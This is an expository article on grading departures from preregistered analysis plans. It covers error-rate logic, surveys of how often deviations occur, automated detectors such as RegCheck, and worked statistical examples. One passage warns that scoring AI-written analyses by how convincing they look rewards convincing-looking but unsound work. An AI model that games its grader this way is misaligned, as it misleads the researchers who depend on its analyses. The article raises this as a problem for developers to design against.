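# Grading justified deviations from a preregistered analysis plan

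## Preregistered analysis plans and why they can be graded

Preregistration is the practice of recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses in a time-stamped document before anyone sees the data. The analysis plan is the part of that document where researchers specify how they will process the data, which tests they will run and how they will interpret the results. According to the textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, the US Food and Drug Administration has promoted public registries of clinical trials since 1997, and medical journal editors now consider a trial for publication only if it was registered. Psychologists adopted preregistration later, in the 2010s, after a crisis over published findings that did not hold up.

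With the plan, a grader (such as a journal reviewer or a language model) can check whether the analyst followed it. However, when the data do not suit the plan, following it can give a worse answer than departing from it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether students remember a lecture better if they write a summary of it straight afterwards. Eighty students hear the lecture, and a randomly chosen half write the summary. In her plan, the researcher says she will measure memory by the number of correct answers on a 20-question quiz one week later, and will exclude any student who finishes the quiz in under two minutes. She will compare the two groups' average scores using Student's t-test, which assumes that the scores in each group roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution.

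The quizzes then turn out to have been too easy. More than half of the students who wrote a summary scored 20 out of 20. The scores pile up at the top of the scale (a ceiling effect), so their distribution is far from normal and the quiz cannot measure how much more the best students remembered. The plan has no contingency rule, meaning an instruction for what to do if a stated condition turns up in the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe a similar invented case and point out that nobody can identify such departures from normality before looking at the data.

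The researcher runs the planned t-test and gets a p-value of 0.07, which is not a finding by the usual convention. She then runs a test that uses only the rank order of the scores, so it does not require them to follow a bell shape, and gets 0.03, which would count as a finding. She reports the rank-based result and explains why. A grader who checks only whether she kept to the plan will mark her down, while one who accepts good reasons for deviating has to decide whether her reason is good and whether she would have found it as persuasive if the t-test had given 0.03. Grading her justification may therefore bring back the open-ended judgement that the plan was meant to remove.

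### What the plan protects

The reason for binding a researcher in this way depends on what a significance test can and cannot show. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that writing a summary makes no difference to the quiz score. Wasserstein and Lazar's 2016 statement for the American Statistical Association, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. So if writing summaries had no effect and the assumptions of the t-test held, about 7 of every 100 such studies would find a difference at least as large as the researcher's. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also depends on the test's assumptions, which is why the ceiling effect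 matters.

Researchers commonly declare an effect when the p-value falls below 0.05. Someone who sticks to that rule will declare an effect in 5% of the studies where none exists. This is the Type I error rate, and it describes the procedure rather than any single result. *Error control*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example with 200 studies. Half of them concern a real effect, and a study detects a real effect 80% of the time, so the researchers make 80 true discoveries and 5 false ones. If the Type I error rate were really 10% and nothing else changed, they would make 10 false discoveries, and the share of discoveries that are false would rise from about 6% to 11%.

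Choosing between a two-sided and a one-sided test after seeing the data can double the false-positive rate, even when the arithmetic is correct. *Preregistration and Transparency* takes up the psychologist David Bakan's 1966 discussion of this choice. A two-sided test counts a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test counts a difference in only one. For the same data, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, provided the difference runs in the chosen direction. A researcher who gets a two-sided p-value of 0.08 can therefore decide that only one direction was ever of interest and report 0.04.

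Suppose this researcher runs many studies in which there is no effect. In 5% of them, the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05 and the researcher declares a finding. In another 5%, it falls between 0.05 and 0.10, and the researcher switches to the one-sided test and declares a finding again. The Type I error rate is therefore 10%, although every report states a threshold of 5%. (It would be 7.5% for a researcher who had a firm prediction and switched only when the data pointed in the predicted direction.) The reported 0.04 is misleading because of what the researcher would have done with other data, which a reader of the finished paper cannot see. Bakan wondered whether there should be a central registry for such decisions, or whether researchers should mail themselves a letter whose postmark would prove what they had decided beforehand.

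Statisticians call the general problem "forking paths", meaning the different analyses that a researcher would have run had the data come out differently. Nosek and colleagues note that correcting a p-value for the number of tests actually run is fairly straightforward. Correcting it for tests that the researcher would have run is harder, because nobody can count them. In the quiz study, the researcher could switch to ranks, drop the easiest questions, compare the proportions of perfect scores, or fit a model that treats a score of 20 as "20 or more". Each option has something in its favor, and if she were free to choose after seeing the results, a p-value below 0.05 would mean very little.

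*False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations to show that undisclosed flexibility in analysis greatly raises the false-positive rate. According to Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), combining four questionable practices in those simulations produced false positives about 60% of the time at a nominal 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) compiles and simulates twelve such strategies. One of the oldest is to keep checking the p-value as data come in and stop once it looks good. In a simulation in *Error control* with no true effect, the p-value dipped below 0.05 after 83 participants per group and then drifted back up. A researcher with unlimited resources could keep collecting data until such a dip occurred, and would therefore find an "effect" every time.

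Researchers can also choose how to compute a measure. The same chapter cites a review of 130 publications that used one laboratory task for aggression, in which participants set the volume and length of a noise blast that an opponent will hear. The publications contained 157 different ways of computing the aggression score. The quiz researcher's plan therefore has to fix the measure and the exclusions as well as the test.

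Researchers can sincerely believe that they predicted what they in fact observed. Nosek and colleagues attribute much of this to faulty memory and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. A dated plan guards against these errors as much as against dishonesty.

Some evidence suggests that registration changes what gets published. *Preregistration and Transparency* reports that Kaplan and Irvin compared trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease from before and after investigators had to register their main outcome. Of the earlier trials, 17 of 30 (57%) found a statistically significant effect, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) of the later ones. This is a correlation, and other things may have changed over the same years. Nosek and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration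 makes findings more reproducible. The argument for preregistration rests mainly on the logic of error rates.

### Why an analysis has no answer key

A grader cannot set the plan aside and simply mark most data analyses right or wrong, as they could a sum. The best-known demonstration is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), which gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked them all whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, with the number of matches and red cards for each player-referee pair.

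Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates, expressed as odds ratios (where 1 means no difference), ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. This range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the two largest estimates were very imprecise and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Still, someone who read only one team's paper would have had about a one in three chance of seeing no significant effect reported. Much of the variation was in the choice of covariates, the other variables an analyst adjusts for, such as a player's position or height. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations.

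The project came close to testing whether a good grader could have picked out the right analyses. Before anyone had seen another team's results, the teams rated how suitable each other's methods were. The methods with consistently favourable ratings produced a median odds ratio of 1.31, and the rest produced 1.28. Later, analysts with expertise in each technique scored the final analyses on seven possible statistical faults, and those scores barely correlated with the estimates (0.06). Choosing the best-rated analyses would not have narrowed the range of answers, even though the ratings may well have tracked quality. Many of those analyses were defensible, meaning that a competent reviewer finds no major methodological error in them, and they still disagreed. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a similar spread among AI analysts, even after an AI auditor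 had screened out the invalid runs.

Several teams in the project had adjusted for a player's club and league, although the data recorded these only at the time of collection and many players had moved during their careers. This is a reasonable objection to the adjustment, but it became a subject of debate only after the teams had compared results, when one team leader noticed that the two covariates might explain why some teams had found nothing. The coordinators then asked the ten teams concerned to rerun their models without the covariates and let each team decide which version to keep. The episode matters for grading justifications because knowledge of the results led people to the objection, even if the objection is sound.

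Preregistration would not have removed the disagreement, as Silberzahn and colleagues say. If all 29 teams had registered their plans and followed them exactly, they would have avoided forking paths but could still have reached different answers. A plan singles out one analysis in advance as the one that counts, but it does not show that this analysis is the best one.

### What a plan gives a grader

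Because the plan specifies one analysis, a grader can check whether the analyst followed it without deciding which analysis is best. For the quiz study, the grader checks whether the scores are out of 20, students who took less than two minutes were excluded, and the reported test is a t-test. This takes little statistical expertise, and two graders working separately should mostly agree.

That is convenient for a journal, but it matters much more when the grade is used to train an AI system. Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the task is a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compute the score by comparing answers. The red-card question has no known solution. A developer who scores such analyses by how convincing they look will get a model that produces convincing-looking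 analyses, whether or not they are sound. A plan written before the data arrived gives the developer something fixed to compare the analysis against, though the comparison answers a narrower question than the one the study set out to answer.

A grader could score three things. Adherence is how closely the analysis matches the plan. Disclosure is whether the analyst reports each departure and the reason for it. Merit is whether a departure brought the conclusion closer to the truth, or at least did not make a false claim easier to support.

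The quiz researcher would get three different marks. On adherence, she passes for the measure and the exclusions but fails for the test. On disclosure, she passes if she states that she had planned a t-test, gives its p-value of 0.07 and explains the switch. If she reported only the 0.03, she would fail, having done much the same as Bakan's researcher.

It is harder to grade whether the researcher was right to switch from the t-test to a rank-based test. Anyone can confirm the ceiling effect from the scores. But some statisticians would keep the t-test anyway, because with forty students in each group it tolerates a fair amount of skew, and ranking the scores can't recover what an easy quiz failed to measure. The researcher also knew both p-values when she chose between the tests.

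Graders can assess adherence and disclosure mostly by comparing documents, though they need some judgement where the plan is vague or an explanation is too thin to count as one. Assessing merit requires judgement throughout, because graders must know the statistics and the subject and form a view on what the analyst would have done had the numbers come out the other way. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit organisation that runs a widely used registry, warns that once analysis has begun it becomes "nearly impossible" to determine whether decisions are justifiable and independent of the outcome. It advises researchers to label any later analysis as exploratory, but makes an exception for data that do not meet the assumptions of the planned test. In that case, it says, researchers should state the plan and the reason for the change, link to the outdated analysis, and use the appropriate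 test, though deciding which test is appropriate still takes judgement.

The grade should account for a deviation's merit, although leaving merit out would be simpler. A grader who scored adherence alone would prefer the t-test on the quiz data no matter what the scores looked like. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that a strict reading of preregistration can lock researchers into a faulty plan. A grader who scored disclosure alone would give full marks to an analyst who tried six tests and openly reported choosing the smallest p-value. Some departures are also plainly improvements. *Preregistration and Transparency* describes a researcher who did not foresee that some participants would turn up too drunk to do the task. Most colleagues would think that excluding those participants made the study a tougher test of the hypothesis, whatever the plan said. Such cases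 are too common to set aside. Willroth and Atherton (2024) describe perfectly followed plans as the exception rather than the norm.

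## What counts as a deviation and how deviations are found

Willroth and Atherton define a deviation as any discrepancy between what researchers preregistered and what they did in the final article. A discrepancy counts whatever its size, cause or effect on the result. The quiz researcher deviated when she reported the rank-based test, and she would also have deviated by testing 81 students instead of the planned 80.

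A grader who applies this definition usually has only the plan and the paper to compare, so researchers can appear to have deviated from a plan they followed. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered psychology studies against their plans and asked the authors to comment. Several replied that removing duplicate internet addresses (a sign that one person has answered a survey twice) was standard practice, so they had left it out of the plan or the paper.

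### Borderline cases

A corrected typo is a deviation if the plan, read literally, describes something other than what the researchers did. Suppose the quiz researcher had written "twenty minutes" in her exclusion rule when she meant two, and then excluded the students who took less than two. A reader comparing the plan with the paper can't tell whether she corrected a slip or moved the threshold after looking at the scores. Claesen and colleagues counted such errors as deviations because authors can disclose them. Willroth and Atherton doubt that a typo is a deviation in the same sense as a changed measure, but they want authors to report typos that alter the plan's meaning. *Reluctance to Downplay*, a set of studies on how people judge moral transgressions, reports "no major deviations" and then discloses a typo in the description of a measure and a yes-or-no variable coded the opposite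 way round from the plan. The reversed coding is still a discrepancy, though a minor one, because it changes the sign of an effect but not its size or p-value.

An unregistered step is not a deviation, because the researchers made no commitment about it. If they plan to adjust for parents' education without specifying how to combine the mother's and father's, any sensible combination fits the plan. But they still make that choice with the data in front of them, which preregistration is meant to prevent. Willroth and Atherton therefore ask authors to list such steps separately, and give an example of their own. They had planned to sort counties into three groups by how rural they were, but had not specified whether the model should treat the groups as categories or as points on a scale. The first author ran the models with a scale, then realised that the team had meant categories, and the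 team changed the main analysis after seeing the results. Both versions gave the same pattern of significant findings. If they had differed, a grader could not have used the plan to decide which one to accept.

A researcher who follows a contingency rule in the plan is adhering to the plan. If the quiz plan had included a rule to switch to ranks when more than a quarter of either group scored 20, the rank-based test would have been the planned test and the t-test would have been the deviation. This applies only if the rule's condition is definite. If the rule begins "if the scores are not normal", the researcher has to decide how far from normal is too far, and that decision was not preregistered.

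When researchers update a plan before they have access to the data, the update replaces the original, so the grader should compare the paper with the updated version. Comparing it with the original would wrongly count the changes as deviations. Claesen and colleagues could not reconstruct the final plan for two studies because there were so many versions and partial updates. An update must record a decision, so a mistake in carrying out the plan is not an update. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that an AI agent designed, ran and wrote up under a researcher's direction. It separates registered amendments from departures discovered only afterwards, such as a leak check that was narrower than planned.

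An extra analysis is normally not a deviation if the authors label it as unplanned, since they have still done everything they promised. Claesen and colleagues left clearly labelled exploratory parts out of their comparison. But even a labelled analysis is a deviation if the plan forbids it. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* tested the psychologist Daryl Bem's claim to have found precognition, under a plan that explicitly ruled out exploratory analyses. The researchers ran one anyway, reasoning that other scientists would do so once the raw data were public. They reported this as a substantial deviation and based the study's conclusions on the planned analysis alone.

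Journal editors disagree about which changes count as deviations. When Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 editors of psychology journals, some said they would not call particular changes deviations at all. The field has no common standard, and many people seem to call a change a deviation only if they think it matters. Authors do this too. Claesen and colleagues coded 162 items and ended up disagreeing with the studies' authors about eight, six of which concerned sample size. In most of those six cases, the authors conceded that they could have described the planned number better but thought the difference too small to count.

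The broad definition works better for grading. If graders may leave out deviations that look harmless, they have to judge deviations while still searching for them, and nobody can check what they left out. For example, one team in that sample planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra child by mistake, and disclosed it. The broad definition counts this as a deviation, even though nobody would hold it against the team.

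### How common deviations are

Claesen and colleagues started with all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017, which came with 38 plans. They dropped four plans because they could not establish which document was the final version, and another seven because basic details were missing (six of those seven contained no statistical analysis). Two raters then compared each remaining study with its plan on six points: hypothesis, variables, sample size, exclusion criteria, procedure and analysis.

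Two of the 27 studies had no deviations. One disclosed all its deviations, nine disclosed none, and 15 disclosed some. The statistical analysis departed from the plan in 18 studies, and in 13 of those the researchers did not fully disclose it. Seventeen studies deviated from their planned exclusion criteria, and 12 of those did not fully disclose it. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of these identified all of them as unplanned. The researchers blamed honest mistakes and reviewers' requests, among other things, and Claesen and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of deliberate concealment. The sample is small and comes from the first years of preregistration in psychology.

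Research in other fields has found similar results. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, of which 65% contained undisclosed deviations. They also cite an examination of 93 plans in economics and political science, in which more than a third of the papers did not keep to the planned hypotheses and 18% tested hypotheses that were not in the plan, usually without disclosing it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports an examination of 459 registered psychology studies, of which 52% omitted a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one.

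The figures for clinical trials are lower, largely because researchers in that field tend to count only changes to outcomes. An outcome is what a trial measures in its patients, and the trial's main conclusion rests on the primary outcome. In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, the TARG Meta-Research Group (2023) pooled the results of earlier articles, almost all of them about clinical research. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. The articles varied so much that a new one could plausibly report anything from 10% to 68% for primary outcomes. The group could not find out how many studies had disclosed their discrepancies for 57 of the 89 articles, so its estimates include both disclosed and undisclosed discrepancies.

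These discrepancies get into print partly because reviewers rarely look for them. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, where only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in their reports and 10% discussed how the paper related to it. Telling reviewers about the registration may not be enough. The TARG group describes a trial in which sending peer reviewers at medical journals information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Comparing a paper with its registration takes time, and software might take over that task.

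### How RegCheck compares a registration with a paper

RegCheck is a free program for this task, developed by psychologists at the University of Bern. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain why they did not simply recommend giving both documents to a chatbot. Small differences in a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. When a model answers several questions at once, an early mistake may also affect later answers. For example, after reporting a false mismatch in the hypotheses, the model may be more likely to report one in the analysis. And the model saves no work if the user has to search both documents to verify its answer.

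The user gives RegCheck the registration and the paper. RegCheck converts both to plain text, then removes the reference lists and any irrelevant studies from the paper. The user also chooses the dimensions to compare, such as sample size or primary outcome, either from a preset list for the field or by writing new definitions.

The program then cuts both texts into short, overlapping passages and uses embeddings to find the ones relevant to each dimension. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. RegCheck computes an embedding for the dimension's name and definition and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. A keyword search adds passages that this step narrowly missed. The program can still miss a relevant passage, but in an interview for the university's magazine, uniAKTUELL's *Transparency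 in clinical trials*, Cummins points out that this stage is deterministic, so the same input always yields the same passages and the program cannot invent a quotation.

RegCheck uses a generative language model only after retrieval. For each dimension, the model receives the retrieved passages with some surrounding text, summarises them, and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, RegCheck makes a separate call to the model for each dimension. The user gets a report that links every verdict to verbatim passages in the two documents, and is expected to check the verdicts against those passages.

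Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial and eleven dimensions. RegCheck finds no deviation on five of them and flags three:

- The investigators registered the change in patients' HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) as the primary outcome, but the paper gives the proportion of patients who got below 7.0%.
- They had planned to exclude patients whose kidney function was below 30 mL/min and in fact excluded everyone below 45.
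- They enrolled 212 patients out of a planned 300 because recruitment was slow.

The other three verdicts are "insufficient evidence". The registry entry contains no ethics approval number or date, so there is nothing to compare. It lists body weight as a secondary outcome, but the program found no passage about it in the paper. The investigators may have dropped that outcome or reported it in a supplement that the user did not upload, so someone has to check.

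It is still unclear how often RegCheck is right. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Cummins and colleagues say that it was generally very accurate in their informal testing and that it has caught deviations members of their team had missed. They give no error rates and advise users to verify all output while a formal evaluation is under way. Human raters disagree about what counts as a deviation, so the evaluation has no answer key. Its main test will be whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as well as they agree with one another. The team also plans to insert known inconsistencies into artificial documents, which would give a true error rate, though on texts less varied than real papers.

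### Detecting changed trial outcomes

Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, measured accuracy on a narrower task, using language models to find changed outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest trial registry. They compared the last version of each registration before the trial began with the latest version, which included the results. The registry stores outcomes in separate fields under fixed headings, so the models did not have to search a whole paper for them.

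The team broke each outcome down into elements. The models first defined the elements in each version, then matched the old outcomes to the new ones, and finally compared the matched pairs element by element. (Time points were an exception, because comparing them directly worked better.) Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, did each task, and the majority answer counted. The team developed the prompts on 225 trials and tested them on another 150. An earlier conference abstract on the same study, Ying, Vorland and colleagues' *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, gives the preliminary accuracy for each element:

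| Element | Example of a change | Preliminary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fasting blood glucose becomes random blood glucose | 87.9% |
| Metric | Change between two time points becomes rate of change | 88.1% |
| Aggregation | A continuous score becomes a category | 87.2% |
| Cutoff | Glucose above 100 mg/dL becomes above 126 mg/dL | 94.5% |
| Time point | 12 and 18 weeks becomes 12 and 24 weeks | 94.8% |

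In the final paper, the models' classifications of the type of change matched the human consensus 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the element. Two human raters agreed with each other 80% to 96% of the time. On the simpler question of whether an outcome had changed, the models detected 97% of the changed outcomes, and 95% of the outcomes they flagged had changed. They identified 195 of the 203 outcomes that had disappeared since the original registration.

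GPT-4o took 96 seconds per trial, while the human raters took about 27 minutes to check a model's answers. These figures do not show how long a comparison from scratch would take. The time saved also depends on how much checking a user is willing to skip. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that raters who saw the model's reasoning may have deferred to it, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

Simpler methods are less accurate. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues prompted GPT-4o alone to look for meaningful changes to primary outcomes. On 100 hand-labelled records, its F1 score was 0.88 for added outcomes, 0.81 for removed ones and 0.67 for modified ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses changes or raises false alarms. Across 27,227 drug trials, GPT-4o found changes to primary outcomes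 after the trial had started in 40.7%. Most of these were modifications, which it detected least accurately, so the total is a rough estimate, though comparing that many trials without a model would be impractical.

### Where mechanical detection stops

A program can probably detect a change to a number, a named test or a clearly defined outcome about as well as a careful person can. The results on trial outcomes support this for well-structured registries, and newer models than the ones Ying and colleagues used should do at least as well. Many plans are less specific, however. In the 75 trials where the team assessed completeness, investigators had fully defined only 12.8% of the outcomes before the trial began. Most often, they had not made clear whether they would analyse an outcome as a continuous score or as categories. Many of the changes the models detected were therefore missing details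 that someone had filled in later. These are closer to unregistered steps than to deviations, and Ying and colleagues recorded them separately as "more complete".

A vague plan can raise a study's adherence score. Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt whenever the paper was compatible with a loosely worded plan, and they concede that this was in a sense unfair to authors who had been precise. Had the quiz researcher planned only to "compare the groups with an appropriate test", no choice of test could have counted as a deviation. The reviewers of the gambling studies instead recorded that they could not determine adherence for 40.6% of their scores. RegCheck's "insufficient evidence" verdict serves the same purpose. A grader needs such a verdict because, without it, the safest way for researchers to score well on adherence is to specify very little in their plans.

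A better model would not remove this limit. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how people and language models classify texts. Human experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Those texts were not analysis plans, but if the same holds for plans, expert graders will often disagree about the same sentences that models disagree about.

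Some deviations leave no trace in the plan or the paper. In one study in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, language models were supposed to audit a particular program, but a mix-up between two data fields gave them the wrong program for 384 readings. All the automated checks passed because they tested only whether the code was identical across conditions, and it was. Comparing the plan with the paper would have missed the error while the author and the agent were unaware of it. Finding it requires access to the code and data, and a check that the models received the intended program.

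Even a correct list of deviations still has to be graded. Ying and colleagues say that their method cannot judge whether a change is important or scientifically justified, and that it ignores when the change happened. Timing matters because investigators who change an outcome before seeing any results cannot have chosen it for its favourable result. In the invented diabetes trial, RegCheck gives the same verdict to a trial that stopped early for lack of patients as to one that swapped its primary outcome without disclosing it. On the quiz study, it should quote the planned t-test beside the reported rank-based test and return "deviation". It would return the same verdict if the t-test had given p = 0.03 and the rank-based test p = 0.07, even though the researcher would have lost a significant result by switching.

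## Three worked examples of data that defeat a plan

After judging that the researcher in the quiz study deviated from her plan, a grader still has to decide whether she should have kept to her t-test. That depends on how much the planned test would have harmed her analysis and what else she could have done, and both depend on what went wrong with the data. The three example studies below are invented and use round numbers. Each is presented with published cases.

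### Illustrative example: groups with unequal variances

A college picks 20 of 100 applicants by lot for a tutoring scheme, and a researcher later compares their test scores with those of the other 80. She planned to use Student's t-test, which assumes that the scores have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) in both groups. But the standard deviation is 2 points among the tutored students and 1 point among the rest.

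This matters because of how the test computes the standard error, which is the amount by which the difference between the two averages would typically vary from one study to the next. Student's test pools the two variances into one, weighting each by the size of its group minus one:

pooled variance = (19 × 2² + 79 × 1²) / 98 = 1.58

Student's standard error = √(1.58 × (1/20 + 1/80)) = 0.31

The 80 untutored students dominate the pooled variance and pull it down. But most of the uncertainty comes from the tutored group, which is both small and variable. The correct formula keeps the variances apart:

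true standard error = √(2²/20 + 1²/80) = 0.46

The researcher declares an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 times the standard error from Student's test, using the normal approximation. That threshold is about 0.62 points, or only 1.34 true standard errors. If tutoring makes no difference on average, chance alone will produce a difference that large about 18% of the time, well above the test's nominal error rate of 5%.

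If instead the 20 tutored students have a standard deviation of 1 and the 80 others have a standard deviation of 2, the pooled variance rises to 3.42 and Student's standard error to 0.46, while the true standard error is 0.32. To be significant, the difference must now exceed 2.87 true standard errors, which happens by chance about 0.4% of the time. False positives become rarer, but the test also misses more real effects. If tutoring raised scores by 0.9 points, Student's test would detect it in about half of such studies, compared with about 80% for a test with the correct standard error.

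Welch's t-test is the usual remedy. It estimates the true standard error from each group's own variance and adjusts the degrees of freedom, which determine how large the t statistic must be to be significant. With 20 variable scores and 80 uniform ones, the degrees of freedom fall from 98 to about 21, and the threshold rises from 1.98 to 2.08.

When both groups have the same size n, the pooled variance is simply the average of the two variances. Both formulas then reduce to √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, so the two tests give the same t statistic. Only the degrees of freedom differ, and in groups of 50 that hardly changes the p-value. Here is what each test gives if the researcher observes a difference of 0.8 points:

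| Groups | Error rate of Student's test | p-value, Student | p-value, Welch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with SD 2, 80 with SD 1 | 18% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 20 with SD 1, 80 with SD 2 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50 with SD 2, 50 with SD 1 | about 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The researcher loses a finding by switching to Welch's test in the first row and gains one by switching in the second, although the statistical reason for switching is equally good in both.

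Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) show that Welch's test controls the Type I error rate better than Student's t-test when variances differ and loses little when they are equal, so they recommend it as the default. Researchers can often tell in advance, from the group sizes alone, that they will need it. *Preregistration and Transparency* includes a sample plan that compares the ratings of 62 films starring Brad Pitt with those of 39 starring Edward Norton and specifies Welch's test because the groups are unequal in size.

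Some researchers object to using Welch's test by default. De Winter (2025), in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"*, confirms by simulation that the test's false-positive rate stays close to 5% for normal data, but finds that the rate is too high when the scores are skewed and the groups differ in size. Curtis (2024), in *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's*, warns R users about the same default and cites results in which Welch's test was more sensitive than Student's to the departures from assumptions found in real data. The tutoring researcher therefore needs to check the shape of the scores as well as their spread. If most of the tutored students score near the top of the scale, with a long tail below, Welch's test may not bring the false-positive rate back to 5%.

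De Winter also argues that equal averages with unequal variances are an implausible null hypothesis. This objection has some merit in a randomised study. The lottery made the two groups alike on average, so if tutoring did nothing for anyone, their scores should vary by about the same amount and Student's test would be fine. The 18% applies to a scheme that helps some students and harms others by amounts that cancel out. Such schemes may be rare, but that does not justify using Student's test, because the test's standard error and any margin of error based on it are wrong whether or not the averages differ. For groups that nobody randomised, such as men and women, unequal variances need no special explanation.

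Plans often don't specify whether t-tests will assume equal variances. *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, a large randomised trial, disclosed that its plan had left this out. The researchers assumed equal variances throughout. That assumption was unregistered, but it can hardly have affected the results if the trial's two arms were close in size, as trial arms usually are.

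To grade a switch from Student's test to Welch's, a grader needs the group sizes, the standard deviations and a plot of each group's scores around its own average. None of these reveals which group did better, so the grader can assess the reason without knowing the result. (If the researcher first ran a test of whether the variances were equal and let it choose for her, the combined procedure has an error rate of its own.)

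### Illustrative example: an exclusion rule that misfires

Another researcher wants to know whether reading about flood risk makes people willing to pay more for flood defences. She randomly assigns 200 people to read an article about floods and 200 to read one about libraries, then asks three questions to check that they read it. Her plan excludes anyone who gets a question wrong. One question asks whether the article described a recent event. The library article clearly does, but the flood article is about a recent report on an old flood, so its careful readers disagree about the answer. The rule removes 55% of the flood group and 35% of the library group.

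That leaves 90 people in one arm and 130 in the other, or 220 of the original 400. The standard error of the difference between two averages is proportional to √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This factor rises from √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.100 to √(1/90 + 1/130) = 0.137, an increase of 37%. If the study originally had an 80% chance of detecting the effect the researcher hoped for, it now has about 53%.

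Bias is a worse problem than lost precision. Suppose the flood article has no effect on anyone. Each arm has 90 careful readers, who would pay an average of $14 a month for flood defences, and 110 hurried readers, who would pay an average of $10, so both arms average $11.80. All the careful readers pass the attention check in both arms. No hurried readers pass it on the flood article, but 40 pass it on the easier library article. After exclusions, the flood arm averages $14 and the library arm averages (90 × 14 + 40 × 10) / 130 = $12.77. The exclusions alone have created a difference of $1.23, because they removed the balance of careful and hurried readers that randomisation had produced. A larger sample would make this false difference look more certain without removing it.

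Aronow, Baron and Pinson set out the statistics of this problem in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (2019). A manipulation check tests whether a treatment registered with the people who received it. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers had dropped people after such checks. They prove with a small counterexample that this can bias the comparison even when both arms lose the same share. A third of the people score 1 whichever arm they are in and fail the check only in arm A. Another third score 0 and fail only in arm B. The rest score 0 and always pass. Each arm loses exactly a third of its members, and the treatment has no effect, yet the people who remain average 0 in arm A and one half in arm B.

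The same thing can happen with real participants. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey about a hypothetical nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory, and told different groups different things about how well conventional weapons would work. Nearly equal shares of two groups failed a check (6.4% and 7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first group and 63.7% in the second. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 33 people who failed attention checks with 919 who met every criterion. The two groups differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those for anxiety, impulsivity and self-control, so people who fail checks are not a random sample of the participants.

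The flood researcher could keep her rule, drop the faulty question or analyse everyone.

If she keeps the rule, she can say that she followed the plan, but it is hard to say what she has estimated. The natural target is the effect on people who would pass the check in either arm. Nobody can identify these people, because each person read only one article. From the failure rates, they could make up as little as 10% of the sample, or 20 people per arm. Aronow and colleagues derive limits for this situation by supposing that the unknown 20 are either the highest or the lowest scorers among those who remain. With two arms, the share of the remaining people to trim from one end is

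failure rate in the other arm / pass rate in this arm

which is 0.35/0.45 = 78% for the flood group and 0.55/0.65 = 85% for the library group. If the scores are roughly normal, the resulting limits lie almost three standard deviations either side of the observed difference. The study then reveals practically nothing about the people the rule was supposed to isolate.

The limits narrow if we assume that everyone who passed on the flood article would also have passed on the library article. The flood group then needs no trimming, and the library group loses 31%. The limits are now about half a standard deviation either side, which is still too wide for most effects in survey research. The data can't confirm the assumption, so a grader would have to decide whether to believe it.

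Dropping the faulty question recovers most of the sample. If the other two questions exclude 10% of each arm, 180 people remain in each, and the standard error is only 5% larger than with everyone. The reason for the change is also specific, and a grader can see the ambiguity by reading the question and both articles. But people answered the remaining questions after reading, so the counterexample still applies, even though the failure rates are equal. The possible bias is smaller because fewer people are excluded.

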